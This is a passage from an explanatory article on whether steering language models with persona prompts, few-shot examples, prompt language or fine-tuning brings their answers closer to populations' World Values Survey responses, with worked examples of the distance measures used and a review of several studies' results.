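# Does steering a language model toward a population's values make its answers match that population's survey answers?

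## Values surveys, a model's default position, and how the gap is measured

A large language model is a computer program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text. For decades, survey researchers have asked people around the world about their values, including whether abortion is ever justifiable and whether most strangers deserve trust. Researchers can ask a model the same questions and compare its answers with those of different populations, such as Jordanians or Finns. They usually find that the model's answers are closest to those of a small set of mostly Western countries.

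A model's *default position* is the set of answers it gives when nobody names a country or group. The *gap* is the measured distance between a model's answers and those of a chosen *target population*, and *steering* is any intervention meant to move the model's answers toward that population's. The easiest method is a persona prompt, in which researchers tell the model to answer as if it were a person from the target country. In a forecasting prompt, they ask it to predict what such a person would say. Researchers also supply sample questions with the population's real answers (few-shot examples), write the prompt in the population's language, train the model further on survey material (fine-tuning), or add a computed direction to its internal activity while it runs (activation steering). *Steerability* is how far and how accurately a model moves toward a chosen target when steered.

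A model's *stated values* are what it says when asked directly about values. Its *latent values* are preferences that researchers infer from its choices, the probabilities it gives to possible answers, or its internal activity. The two can differ, and a survey questionnaire mostly measures stated values.

### The World Values Survey

The usual measure of a population's values is the World Values Survey (WVS), which the political scientist Ronald Inglehart of the University of Michigan and colleagues developed from the European Values Study in 1981. National teams of social scientists run it in waves several years apart, using a common questionnaire of about 250 questions (Institute for Futures Studies, *World Values Survey*). Seven waves are complete, the last covering 2017 to 2022. An eighth began in January 2024. The Center for Political Studies' *WVS World Values Survey* page lists its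 planned end as 2026, while Alexander (2022), in *Tracking the Pulse of the People*, expects it to run until the end of 2028.

In each country, the World Values Survey team draws a random sample of adults living in private households, whatever their nationality or language. The seventh wave required an effective sample of 1,200 people in countries with more than two million inhabitants, 1,000 in smaller ones, and at least 1,500 in very large and diverse ones such as China and Brazil. Most interviews were face to face, though the United States, Canada and the Netherlands used the web or telephone. Teams had to translate the questionnaire into every language that at least 15% of the population speaks. The seventh wave ended with 97,220 respondents in 66 countries and territories, according to GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*.

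Samples of this size limit how precisely anyone can say that a model matches a country. A simple random sample of 1,200 has a margin of error of up to about three percentage points on a yes-or-no question. Alexander reports that in South Africa, where the team wanted a margin below two points, interviewers spoke to 4,000 people in seven languages in late 2024. If a model's answers fall within the margin, the survey cannot show a closer match.

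### From ten questions to a map

Inglehart and the political scientist Christian Welzel reduced ten of the 250 questions to two axes, so that each country becomes a point on a "cultural map". Each axis uses five questions, and the Institute for Futures Studies' *Inglehart’s values* sheet gives their wording.

The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and is based on five measures. Four are questions about the importance of God in the respondent's life (on a scale of 1 to 10), whether abortion can be justified, national pride, and whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing. The fifth is an index of the qualities people want children to learn, in which obedience and religious faith count toward the traditional end and independence and determination toward the secular-rational end. The horizontal axis runs from survival to self-expression values. For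 this axis, interviewers ask how happy people are, whether they have signed a petition or might do so, whether homosexuality can be justified, and whether most people can be trusted. They also ask which two of four national goals matter most: keeping order, giving people more say in government, fighting rising prices, or protecting free speech.

The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), the latest version, describes its vertical axis as the weight of religious doctrine in a society and its horizontal axis as people's freedom from obligations to kin in planning their lives. Countries' positions relative to one another have been very stable since the early 1980s, although populations move toward the upper right as they grow richer and better educated.

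Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, rebuilt the map in order to put models on it, in a study they later extended to models released up to May 2024. They started from 393,536 survey responses, collected between 2005 and 2022 by the WVS and the European Values Study. They standardised every answer (subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation) so that a ten-point question and a three-point question count on the same footing. Principal component analysis then gave them the weighted sums of the ten answers along which respondents differ most. They kept the first two and applied a varimax rotation, which turns the axes until each question weighs heavily on one and lightly on the other. A last step puts the scores on the map's customary scale:

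$$x = 1.81 \times PC_1 + 0.38 \qquad y = 1.61 \times PC_2 - 0.01$$

A respondent with a first component score of 1 therefore has an x-coordinate of 2.19. A country's point is the average of its survey-year averages, each taken over that year's respondents.

The map's two axes capture only 39% of the variation in respondents' answers to the ten questions. The map excludes Egypt, Kuwait, Qatar, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan because the data for each contain no valid answers to at least one of the questions, which leaves 107 countries and territories. The Institute for Futures Studies warns that the familiar published maps are hand-drawn and approximate, so distances have to be measured from the computed coordinates.

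To place a model, Tao and colleagues asked it the same ten questions and put its answers through the same weights. The gap is then the straight-line, or Euclidean, distance between the model's point and the country's:

$$d = \sqrt{(x_{model} - x_{country})^2 + (y_{model} - y_{country})^2}$$

With a model at (1.5, 0.5) and a country at (0, −1.5), the differences are 1.5 and 2.0 and the distance is 2.5.

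### Three ways to read a model's answer

Measuring the gap requires knowing what the model's answer is. Tao and colleagues took one chosen option per question. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choice, to zero, and averaged over ten wordings of an opening line to reduce the effect of phrasing. Most of the wordings told the model it was an average or typical person, and one called it a "world citizen". None named a country, but "average human being" is already a mild instruction, and a model without it might answer differently.

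A second method uses *the probabilities of answer tokens*. Before a model writes "A" or "B", it computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Researchers can treat the probabilities of the answer letters as the model's *response distribution*, the share of answers falling on each option. The third method is to have the model *write out a distribution*, such as 25% for A, 20% for B, and so on.

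Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, checked these methods on a case with a known answer. They told models how biased a coin was and asked for a flip. The token probabilities for heads and tails were far from the stated bias. The models did much better when they wrote out the percentages, or when they wrote a string of 30 flips and the researchers counted the heads. So a model can be given the correct proportion and still fail to produce answers in that proportion.

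On opinion questions, the method of reading a model's answers mattered more than the choice of model. Meister and colleagues steered several models toward groups such as American Democrats or the people of a given country, and scored them by total variation distance, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible. GPT-4 averaged 0.23 when it wrote out the distribution and 0.55 when the researchers read its raw token probabilities. Giving every option an equal share would have scored 0.36, which is worse than the first result but much better than the second. Older studies that relied on token probabilities alone therefore probably understated what models could do. Written-out distributions are also ambiguous, because a model that writes "62% would say yes" may be describing other people without taking a position itself.

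### Distances between distributions

Total variation distance compares two response distributions option by option. If *p* is the population's share on each option and *q* the model's, then

$$TV = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

Suppose 62% of a population say yes and 38% say no, while 80% of the model's answers are yes and 20% are no. The shares differ by 0.18 for each option, and half the sum of those differences is 0.18. This means 18% of the model's answers would have to change from yes to no to match the population's split.

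The measure has no notion of order. On a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", a model that misses by one step pays as much as one that misses by three. The Wasserstein distance repairs this by counting how far the answers have to travel. Dividing by the longest possible journey, which on a scale of *N* options is *N* − 1 steps, keeps it between 0 and 1. If *P<sub>k</sub>* and *Q<sub>k</sub>* are the shares of people and of model answers on option *k* or any earlier one, the normalized form is

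$$W = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{k=1}^{N-1} |P_k - Q_k|$$

Suppose half a population chooses option 1 on a four-point question and half chooses option 2. One model splits its answers evenly between options 1 and 3, and another splits them evenly between options 1 and 4. Total variation from the population is 0.5 for both models. The normalized Wasserstein distance is 0.17 for the first model, because half its answers are one step too high, and 0.33 for the second, because half its answers are two steps too high.

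*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) calculates an alignment score by subtracting this distance from 1 and averaging over questions. Scores of this kind can make a model look better aligned than it is. If a population splits 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent over four options, a model that knows nothing about the country and gives each option 25 percent still scores 0.83.

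### Where models sit by default

Tao and colleagues tested five OpenAI models. For four of them they report the nearest and furthest countries, with no country named in the prompt:

| Model | Nearest country (distance) | Furthest country (distance) | Average distance over all countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Sweden (0.24) | Jordan (5.14) | 3.35 |
| GPT-4 | Australia (0.86) | Jordan (4.19) | 2.69 |
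| GPT-4-turbo | Netherlands (0.21) | Jordan (4.34) | 2.71 |
| GPT-4o | Finland (0.20) | Jordan (4.10) | 2.42 |

The fifth, GPT-3, averaged 2.39. All five models lean toward self-expression on the horizontal axis, but their positions on the vertical axis vary, with no trend over time. Tao and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including the English prompts, the mix of training text and the human feedback that developers used to tune the later models. They could not separate these causes because OpenAI has published little about how it trained the models.

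Liu and colleagues used a wider range of questions. They gave 144 items from the seventh wave to eight models, including GPT-5 and the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, had each model write out a distribution of answers, and compared the results with 66 countries. DeepSeek-R1 came closest to the United States (0.897) and Chile (0.895) and was furthest from Egypt (0.786) and Myanmar (0.788). Its distance from Egypt was about twice its distance from the United States. DeepSeek-R1 did not match China well, and the countries it matched better and worse were similar to GPT-4's. GPT-5 had the highest average score, 0.862. Shuffling the answer options or changing the formatting examples barely altered which countries a model matched best.

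Liu and colleagues also measured how well the average human answer, pooled over countries, fits each country. A country whose people answer much like the world average will look close to almost any middling set of answers, so a high raw score is weak evidence that a model leans toward that country in particular. DeepSeek-R1 fitted most countries worse than the average human answer did, with the largest shortfalls in developing countries such as Myanmar, Egypt and Libya. It fitted the United States about as well as the average did, and some other rich countries better. The model's raw score for Chile is among the highest, but the average human answer fits Chileans even better.

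Tao and colleagues found Finland closest and Liu and colleagues found the United States closest partly because their data covered different countries. Finland and Sweden did not take part in the WVS's seventh wave, so Liu and colleagues could not have found a model closest to either. Tao and colleagues had data for both from earlier WVS waves and the European Values Study. The two teams also used different models, questions and distance measures.

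Changing the questionnaire can move a model further than that. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) gave eight models the 24 questions of the VSM13, a survey in the tradition of the social psychologist Geert Hofstede that deals largely with work, bosses and rules. They compared the models with only six countries (China, France, India, Iran, Japan and the United States), adding up the differences on the survey's six cultural dimensions. Five models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1, were closest to the United States, while GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 were closer to Iran than to the other five countries. Tao and colleagues, by contrast, placed the GPT-4 family beside Australia and far from the Muslim-majority countries on their map. A model's default position is always relative to a particular set of questions. The Western lean recurs often enough, in models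 from several companies, to count as well established for models released up to 2025, all of which have since had successors, but the single nearest country deserves much less weight.

### What a single answer leaves over

The way an answer is read also limits how much steering can achieve. Suppose again that 62% of a population say yes and 38% say no, and that the model gives a single answer. A "yes" counts as 100% yes, so its total variation distance from the population is ½ × (0.38 + 0.38) = 0.38. For a "no", the distance is 0.62. Steering can therefore reduce the distance by at most 0.24, by changing a "no" to a "yes", and it cannot improve a model that already says yes. In general, the smallest distance a single answer can leave is 1 minus the share of the most popular option, or 0.65 on a five-option question where that share is 35%.

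A model that wrote out an even split for the 62–38 population would be only 0.12 away, despite knowing nothing about which side is ahead. Meister and colleagues include a baseline that puts everything on each group's most popular answer, and it scored 0.71, twice as bad as the 0.36 for equal shares. (The size of that figure is odd. By their own formula it implies that the most popular answer drew only 29% of people on average, which is low for questions that often have four options, so it is better not to lean on it.)

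The minimum is mostly invisible on the cultural map because the map compares averages. A model that answers 5 on the ten-point abortion question exactly matches a country whose average is 5, even if half of its people answered 1 and half answered 9.

### The share of the gap closed

To compare steering across countries that start at different distances, one can express the change as a fraction of the original gap:

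$$\text{share of the gap closed} = \frac{\text{gap before} - \text{gap after}}{\text{gap before}}$$

If steering reduces a distance from 0.40 to 0.30, it closes 25% of the gap. If the distance grows from 0.20 to 0.30, the share closed is −50%. Alignment scores need converting to distances first. A rise in alignment from 0.80 to 0.85 means the distance has fallen from 0.20 to 0.15, which also closes 25% of the gap. For the single-answer model above, changing "no" to "yes" closes 0.24 of 0.62, or 39%, which is the most any steering method could achieve.

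The fraction of the gap closed is unstable when the starting gap is small. If one country's distance falls from 4.0 to 2.0 and another's grows from 0.2 to 0.6, the average distance drops from 2.1 to 1.3, closing 38% of the average gap. But the fractions for the two countries are 50% and −200%, which average to −75%. Both calculations are correct, and a headline could report either figure.

For the same reason, percentages from different measures cannot be compared. In the earlier four-point question, half the population chose option 1 and half chose option 2. If the model always answers 4 and steering moves it to 3, total variation stays at 1 because nobody in the population chose either answer, so the share of the gap closed is zero. The normalized Wasserstein distance falls from 0.83 to 0.50, which closes 40% of the gap. If steering had moved the model to option 2 instead, the shares would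 have been 50% for total variation and 80% for Wasserstein distance.

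## The case that steering closes much of the gap

A model's training text comes from most of the world's societies and describes them. It contains newspapers, novels, religious argument and a good deal of social science, very probably including reports on the World Values Survey itself. On the optimistic view of steering, a model has therefore learned how populations differ, and its default answers show only how it responds when nobody has told it whose answers to give. An instruction or some further training should get it to answer as a particular population would. Tao and colleagues hold a version of this view and repeat a description of language models as "compression algorithms" of human culture.

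If the view is right, steering should work better on models that know more. Training a model on some questions and countries should also improve its answers for others, because the training would draw on knowledge the model already has.

Early results were poor. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic asked its model Claude how someone from a given country would answer questions from the WVS and the Pew Research Center's international surveys. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues write in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) that naming a country could bring out stereotyped justifications. According to Liu and colleagues, translating the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish did not move Claude's answers toward those of the languages' speakers.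 Tao and colleagues cite a five-country test in which GPT-3 still misrepresented local values when given persona prompts.

### Naming the country

Tao and colleagues then ran the persona test on a much larger scale. They asked the same five OpenAI models the ten cultural-map questions for each of 107 countries and territories, each time telling the model that it was an average human being born and living there. They used the same ten wordings as before, except with GPT-3, which OpenAI withdrew after they had tried only one wording.

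| Model | Average distance, no country named | Average distance, persona prompt | Share of the average gap closed | Countries brought closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 12% | 80% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 16% | 73% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 39% | 78% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 35% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 35% | 71% |

Before steering, GPT-3 and GPT-4o are at almost the same average distance from countries' survey answers. GPT-4o did better because it responded far more strongly to the country's name, as one would expect if it knew more about countries, and not because its default was more central. The improvement came in one jump between GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, and the next two models did not improve further. The newer models moved further when they moved in the right direction, but they did not do so for more countries.

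The remaining average distance of 1.57 is large, roughly the distance between GPT-4o's default position and Uruguay. The average could also fall without a model distinguishing between countries. The default positions are toward one edge of the map, far from most countries, so moving toward the middle whenever a prompt named any country would shorten the average distance. Individual cases are better evidence that a model can represent a particular country's values. GPT-4o's distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, though its distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43.

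Wedgwood and colleagues tested newer models from four companies: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. They used 101 WVS questions and 13 combinations of country and language, and had the model choose one option per question. They scored each choice against the full response distribution, mostly by normalized Wasserstein distance. Their persona prompt closed much less of the gap than Tao and colleagues' had. For Gemini the distance fell from 0.368 to 0.309, or 16%, and for GPT-5.4 from 0.344 to 0.313, or 9%. Claude and Qwen each managed about 6%. (Forecasting prompts did better than persona prompts for three of the four.)

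These results do not show that models became harder to steer between 2024 and 2026. A single answer cannot match a divided population however well the model knows it, so no prompt could eliminate all of the distance of about 0.3. The choice of questions also matters. In Wedgwood and colleagues' results, steering worked best on religion, also helped on gender roles and on work and material security, and worked worst on trust in institutions and on democracy. The cultural map's ten questions cover topics such as the importance of God, abortion, homosexuality and obedience in children, but none cover confidence in courts or the fairness of elections. Because they lean toward the topics on which models are easiest to steer, 35% is probably too high for the questionnaire as a whole.

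### Showing the model real survey answers

Liu and colleagues compared persona prompts, few-shot examples and prompt language, alone and in combination. They used their 144 questions and eight models on ten countries: Argentina, Brazil, Chile, China, Germany, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Uruguay and Vietnam. The models again wrote out percentages.

Every prompt contained five sample questions with percentages to show the model the format. In the unsteered and persona conditions, the percentages were random, and the team told the model to ignore them. In the few-shot condition, they were the target country's real results, and the team kept the persona instruction. For the language conditions, the team translated the instructions and took the questions from the WVS's translated questionnaires.

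The table gives alignment scores, with the share of the gap closed in brackets. The last column averages the team's scores over all eight models and ten countries.

| Steering | GPT-5, China | GPT-5, Germany | All models and countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, in English | 0.835 | 0.883 | 0.847 |
| None, in the country's language | 0.860 (15%) | 0.880 (−2%) | 0.862 (10%) |
| Persona, in English | 0.895 (37%) | 0.913 (26%) | 0.860 (9%) |
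| Persona, in the country's language | 0.898 (38%) | 0.913 (26%) | 0.872 (17%) |
| Persona and few-shot examples, in English | 0.900 (39%) | 0.898 (13%) | 0.871 (16%) |
| Persona and few-shot examples, in the country's language | 0.904 (42%) | 0.922 (33%) | 0.883 (23%) |

With all three methods together, GPT-5's score for China rose from 0.8348 to 0.9041. On a four-option question, the distance fell from about half a step on the scale to under a third of a step. China was GPT-5's best case. Across the ten countries, the three methods together closed about 26% of GPT-5's average gap, close to the 23% for all models.

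Few-shot examples give the model some results from the survey it is supposed to match. A gain from them is therefore weaker evidence of what the model already knew than a gain from the country's name alone, and the method works only where someone has already run a survey. This hardly matters for GPT-5 and China, because the persona prompt in English had already closed 37% of the gap and adding five real survey results closed only about two points more. The examples mattered more for DeepSeek-V3, raising the share of its gap with China that was closed from 16% with the persona prompt to 40%.

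The examples may also help for reasons that have little to do with the country. They replace random percentages with realistic ones, and a model could learn from them how survey answers usually spread over a scale. Showing the model another country's real results would settle this, but Liu and colleagues did not run that control.

How much an example reveals depends on how researchers choose it. For each test question, Meister and colleagues gave the model the five most similar questions with the group's real answers, as a researcher could do with existing data on related topics. Liu and colleagues used the same five questions for all of a country's test questions, so most test questions weren't closely related to any example. They still found that few-shot examples generally worked better than a persona prompt alone, and report that this agrees with Meister and colleagues.

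The advantage is not universal. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, steered models toward groups of Americans defined by traits such as region or ideology. Llama 3 70B had a Wasserstein distance of 0.138 when the prompt stated the group in a question-and-answer format. Adding the five most similar questions with their real answers raised the distance to 0.166.

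The clearest support in Liu and colleagues' study for the idea that steering draws on knowledge comes from a side experiment on model size. They gave the same hints to Qwen2.5 models ranging from half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 72 billion. With persona, examples and Chinese combined, the smallest model closed 5% of its gap with China, the 7-billion model 19% and the 72-billion model 33%. For Germany, the smallest closed 6% and the largest 26%.

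### Does the language of the prompt matter?

Liu and colleagues report that switching the prompt to the country's language helped in over 82% of 240 comparisons (eight models, ten countries and three starting prompts). Wedgwood and colleagues also tested language alone and found almost no effect. Compared with asking in English, asking in the local language without naming a country reduced the distance by 0.012 for Gemini but increased it by 0.005 for GPT-5.4, 0.010 for Claude and 0.034 for Qwen.

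Part of the conflict comes from comparing how often a method helps with how much it helps. A method can help in four cases out of five, but only slightly each time. In Liu and colleagues' tables, language alone raised the alignment score by 0.015 on average, about a tenth of the starting distance. For GPT-5, the average rise was 0.009, and scores rose for six of the ten countries. Both teams use a scale from 0 to 1 and mainly the same distance measure, so GPT-5's result would fall well within Wedgwood and colleagues' range.

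That does not dispose of the negative results, and the designs differ in ways that should matter.

| | Liu and colleagues | Wedgwood and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the prompt asks for | How "humans may respond" | The option closest to "your view" |
| Form of the answer | Percentages for every option | One option |
| Whom the answer should match | The people of one country | Everyone interviewed in that language |
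| Languages | Eight, none of them English | Seven, including English |
| Newest OpenAI model | GPT-5 | GPT-5.4 |

In Wedgwood and colleagues' language-only condition, the models' chosen answers changed but did not move closer to those of the language's speakers. Counting movement in any direction, the answers moved by 0.105 to 0.137, depending on the model. This makes the form of the answer an unlikely explanation for the result. A single choice can hide a small shift that written-out percentages would show, such as a drop from 60% "yes" to 52% under Russian wording, but the language did change the choices here.

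The choice of target population probably explains more of the difference between the two studies. Prompting in a language that many countries share is a poor way to match any one of them, as Liu and colleagues found with Spanish. In the language-only comparisons in their tables, the local language helped in 50 of 56 cases for the seven countries with other languages, but in only 14 of 24 for Argentina, Chile and Uruguay. They suggest that a Spanish prompt produces the average opinion of Spanish-speaking countries. Wedgwood and colleagues' set includes many widely shared languages, such as Arabic, Spanish, French and English. They compared language-only answers with those of all the language's speakers together, which is fairer than comparing them with one country's, but a pool of Egyptians, Jordanians and Moroccans is still hard to match with one answer. Three of their 13 combinations are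 in English, where the language-only prompt is the same as the baseline, and this pulls the average effect toward zero.

The request itself also matters, because a prompt in Japanese can point the model toward Japanese people when it asks how humans may respond, but not when it asks for the model's own view. On this account, the language indirectly names the country and should add little once the prompt names the country outright.

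Liu and colleagues' data only partly support this account. For GPT-5 and China, switching to Chinese gave a benefit of 0.025 without a persona and 0.003 with one, which fits the account. For Japan, the benefit of switching to Japanese was 0.020 without a persona and 0.024 with one. Across all models and countries, it was 0.015 without and 0.012 with, so most of the small benefit remains when the persona already specifies the country. Perhaps questions in a language draw out more of what its speakers have written, or perhaps it helps that the model gets the same wording as the people interviewed. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

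A model's skill in a language does not ensure that its answers match the values of the people who speak it. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) compared Google's Gemma models, the OLMo models of the research institute AI2 and successive OpenAI models with WVS data in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. Gemma models with better language ability had a closer cultural match, but the other two families showed no consistent relationship. Wedgwood and colleagues asked Jais-2-8B, a model built for Arabic, to predict survey answers in Egypt, Jordan and Morocco. Its predictions were slightly further from the survey than its baseline answers (by 0.022), while GPT-5.4's were 0.114 closer. Jais is a far smaller model, so this result is weak evidence about how well a large Arabic-first model could do.

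Prompts that name the country are therefore worth writing in the local language, particularly when that language is spoken mainly in one country. Using the local language alone is an unreliable way to steer the model.

### Training a model on its own answers

Unlike prompting, fine-tuning changes the model itself. It is usually done with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which saves computing resources by freezing the original parameters and training a small set of added ones.

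The purest test of whether the knowledge is already inside the model is to train it without giving it any real survey answers. Xu, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models*, did this with a method they call CultureSPA. It has four steps:

1. The model reads sample questions from the WVS and writes new ones, about 1,000 for each of 13 topics. After filtering, 12,847 remain.
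2. It answers every new question once with no country named and once for each of 18 countries.
3. The researchers keep only the answers that changed when the prompt named a country. With Llama 3 8B this left 62,127 examples, or 27% of the total.
4. They fine-tune the model on those examples, with the country named in the prompt.

Xu and colleagues base the third step on the idea that an answer the model gives for everyone probably reflects its default leaning, while one that shifts when the prompt says "Kenya" more likely reflects something the model knows about Kenya. They checked this by training on the unchanged answers instead. That improved the match with some countries the model already favoured, such as Canada and Britain, but made it significantly worse for countries in Asia and Africa.

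Their score, out of 100, compares the model's single answers with the most common answer in each country. Llama 3 8B scored 62.3 with no country named and 66.2 with a persona prompt. After training, it scored 67.3 with the same prompt and 68.0 in a variant where it also had to consider how the country relates to others. The prompt therefore added about four points, and training added one to two more. The best result, 69.1, combined training with few-shot examples and the instruction to compare cultures, and it closes 18% of the original gap between 62.3 and 100. Training helped Mistral 7B more, raising its score with the persona prompt from 61.7 to 65.6.

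These gains are modest, which shows that once the prompt had named the country, this method could get little more out of an 8-billion-parameter model. Apart from the few-shot examples, which contain real survey answers, the model received no outside information about any country, so the gains from training must come from what it had already learned.

### Training on real response distributions

Other researchers train on the survey answers themselves. (CultureLLM, an earlier method, multiplies a small set of WVS questions into a larger training set.) Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, aimed at the whole distribution. Each training example asks how someone from a certain country would answer a WVS question and lists the options by letter. The researchers read the model's probabilities for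 the letters, rescale them to add up to 1, and compare them with the country's real shares. If *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of people who chose option *i* and *q<sub>i</sub>* the model's probability for it, the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Training adjusts the added parameters to reduce this loss. Suppose 70% of a population say yes and 30% say no. A model that gives each option 50% has a loss of 0.08. A model that gives "yes" 95% has a loss of 0.32, even though it ranks the more common answer first, because it gives only 5% to the answer that 30% of the population chose. The loss is zero only when the model gives "yes" 70% and "no" 30%.

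Cao and colleagues trained seven models on 46 countries and roughly the first 160 questions of the WVS. They tested the models on questions from the end of the questionnaire, eight African countries and 11 middle-income countries, all held out from training. As a control, they replaced the country in the test prompt with a random one and still scored the answer against the original country. The table shows the normalized Wasserstein distance averaged over all the held-out tests.

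| Model | Before training | After training, wrong country named | After training, right country named | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 0.098 | 0.082 | 0.078 | 20% |
| Vicuna 1.5 13B | 0.095 | 0.080 | 0.071 | 25% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.101 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 26% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.136 | 0.076 | 0.067 | 51% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 0.109 | 0.085 | 0.081 | 26% |
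| Distilled Qwen 14B | 0.100 | 0.082 | 0.075 | 25% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 0.110 | 0.082 | 0.078 | 29% |

Every model improved. Llama 3 8B Instruct closed 51% of its gap, but it also started with by far the largest one. Developers tune "instruct" models to follow requests, and Meister and colleagues note that such tuning tends to concentrate token probabilities on a few options. Some of the improvement probably came from correcting that distortion, since the gap for the version without this tuning started at 0.101 and fell to 0.075.

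The control is more damaging to the optimistic view. With the wrong country in the prompt, the trained models kept between 63% and 88% of their improvement. Most of what they learned must be true of survey answers nearly everywhere, such as how people spread over a four-point scale or that almost everybody calls family very important. Naming the right country closed only another 4% to 9% of the original gap. (The control is a little harsh, because a random country will sometimes resemble the right one.)

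Country knowledge does appear in one part of the results. For the African countries on familiar questions, Llama 3 8B Instruct reached 0.060 with the right country name and 0.077 with a wrong one. The training data included no answers from Kenya or Zimbabwe, so the model must have combined other countries' answers with information it already had about these two. On new questions about the same countries, the figures were 0.080 and 0.082, so the right name made almost no difference.

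Before training, the country's name made hardly any difference to any of the seven models. Training produced some sensitivity to the country, but little of it carried over to questions the models had not seen. Cao and colleagues report that their method also beat plain prompting on a separate Pew survey, but they caution against using such models to simulate surveys today.

Suh and colleagues used the same loss on far more data. Their training set, SubPOP, pairs 3,229 questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel with the answers of groups within the United States. They tested the trained models on Pew surveys about other topics and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which is run by a different institution.

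They also calculated two reference points that most studies of steering lack. On the Pew questions, giving every option an equal share differs from the respondents' answers by 0.178. A fresh sample of respondents from the same group differs from the original by 0.031, so no model can be expected to do better. Llama 3 70B's difference was 0.138 with the best prompt and 0.094 after training, which is a 32% reduction and closes 41% of the gap to the 0.031 floor. On the General Social Survey, it fell from 0.160 to 0.096, a 40% reduction.

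This is the strongest evidence among the fine-tuning tests that what a model learns carries over to other surveys, because the topics, the question style and the polling organisation all changed. The training set is 6.5 times as large as earlier ones, which may be one reason it worked. But the groups all live in one country and answer in one language, and Cao and colleagues' control suggests that some of the improvement may again come from learning about surveys in general. The result does not show that a model trained on Americans, or on 46 countries, would learn what distinguishes a country left out of its training.

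The most recent and smallest attempt is *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, September 2026). Czolgowski and Iyasele divided respondents from China, Slovakia and the United States into 63 groups by sex, age and education. They asked models 100 times per group how important God is on a scale of 1 to 10. For each of two models, they picked the five groups it matched worst, fine-tuned it on those groups' most common answers to WVS questions unrelated to religion, and then asked about God again.

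Bielik-11B is a Polish model, and the five groups whose survey answers it matched worst were all American. After less than 15 minutes of training on a single processor, the distance between its answers and theirs fell for all five groups, by 16.8% on average. For Qwen3-4B, a Chinese model whose worst-matched groups were all Chinese, the distance rose by 13.9%.

Czolgowski and Iyasele interpret the Bielik result as cultural knowledge that transferred from politics and family life to religion. Their other measurements suggest that the model merely learned to give higher numbers. Of the 12 American groups they had not trained on, the match improved for six and got worse for six, although a model that had learned about Americans should have done better on these groups. The match also improved for 20 of 23 Slovak groups and got much worse for Chinese groups. Giving higher numbers would produce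 this pattern, since Americans and Slovaks rate God's importance at 6.7 and 6.4 on average and the Chinese at 2.8.

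## The objection that a matched average is not a matched population

A lucky shift like that of Czolgowski and Iyasele's Polish model can score well on most measures of steering, because they compare the model with a whole country, represented as one point on a map or one pooled response distribution. Critics object that this misses the pattern of disagreement within a population. Old and young people may answer differently, and people who disagree about religion may also disagree about authority. A model could reproduce the national figures for every question and still get these patterns wrong.

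In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT a series of personas and asked how warmly each felt toward 11 social and political groups. The average scores came close to those of the 2016–2020 American National Election Study, but the answers missed much of the range of real opinion and much of how opinion varies with demographic traits.

### Same total, different groups

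*Population Fidelity* (Da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the objection with three invented groups of equal size, whose answers average 4, 5 and 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. Three imaginary models each reproduce the pooled answers exactly but distribute them differently among the groups.

| | Average of A, B, C | Accuracy | Adaptability | Structure | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
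| Survey | 4, 5, 6 | | | | |
| Flattened | 5, 5, 5 | 0.93 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exaggerated | 3.3, 5, 6.7 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.82 |
| Swapped | 4, 6, 5 | 0.93 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

*Accuracy* is 1 minus the average normalized Wasserstein distance between each group's real answers and the model's answers for that group. This measure does not distinguish between the three models.

*Adaptability* concerns how much the groups differ from one another. Da Silva and colleagues measure the distance between every pair of groups, once in the survey and once in the model, and divide the model's median by the survey's:

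$$A = \frac{\text{median distance between groups in the model}}{\text{median distance between groups in the survey}}$$

The score is *A* or 1/*A*, whichever is smaller, so halving the differences costs as much as doubling them.

*Structure* concerns which groups differ. It is the rank correlation between the two lists of distances, with negative values set to zero. In the survey, A and C are furthest apart (0.20), and the other two pairs are 0.10 apart. In the swapped model, A and B are furthest apart. The correlation is −0.5, so the structure score is 0.

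The overall Population Fidelity Score is the geometric mean of the three:

$$PFS = (S_{accuracy} \times S_{adaptability} \times S_{structure})^{1/3}$$

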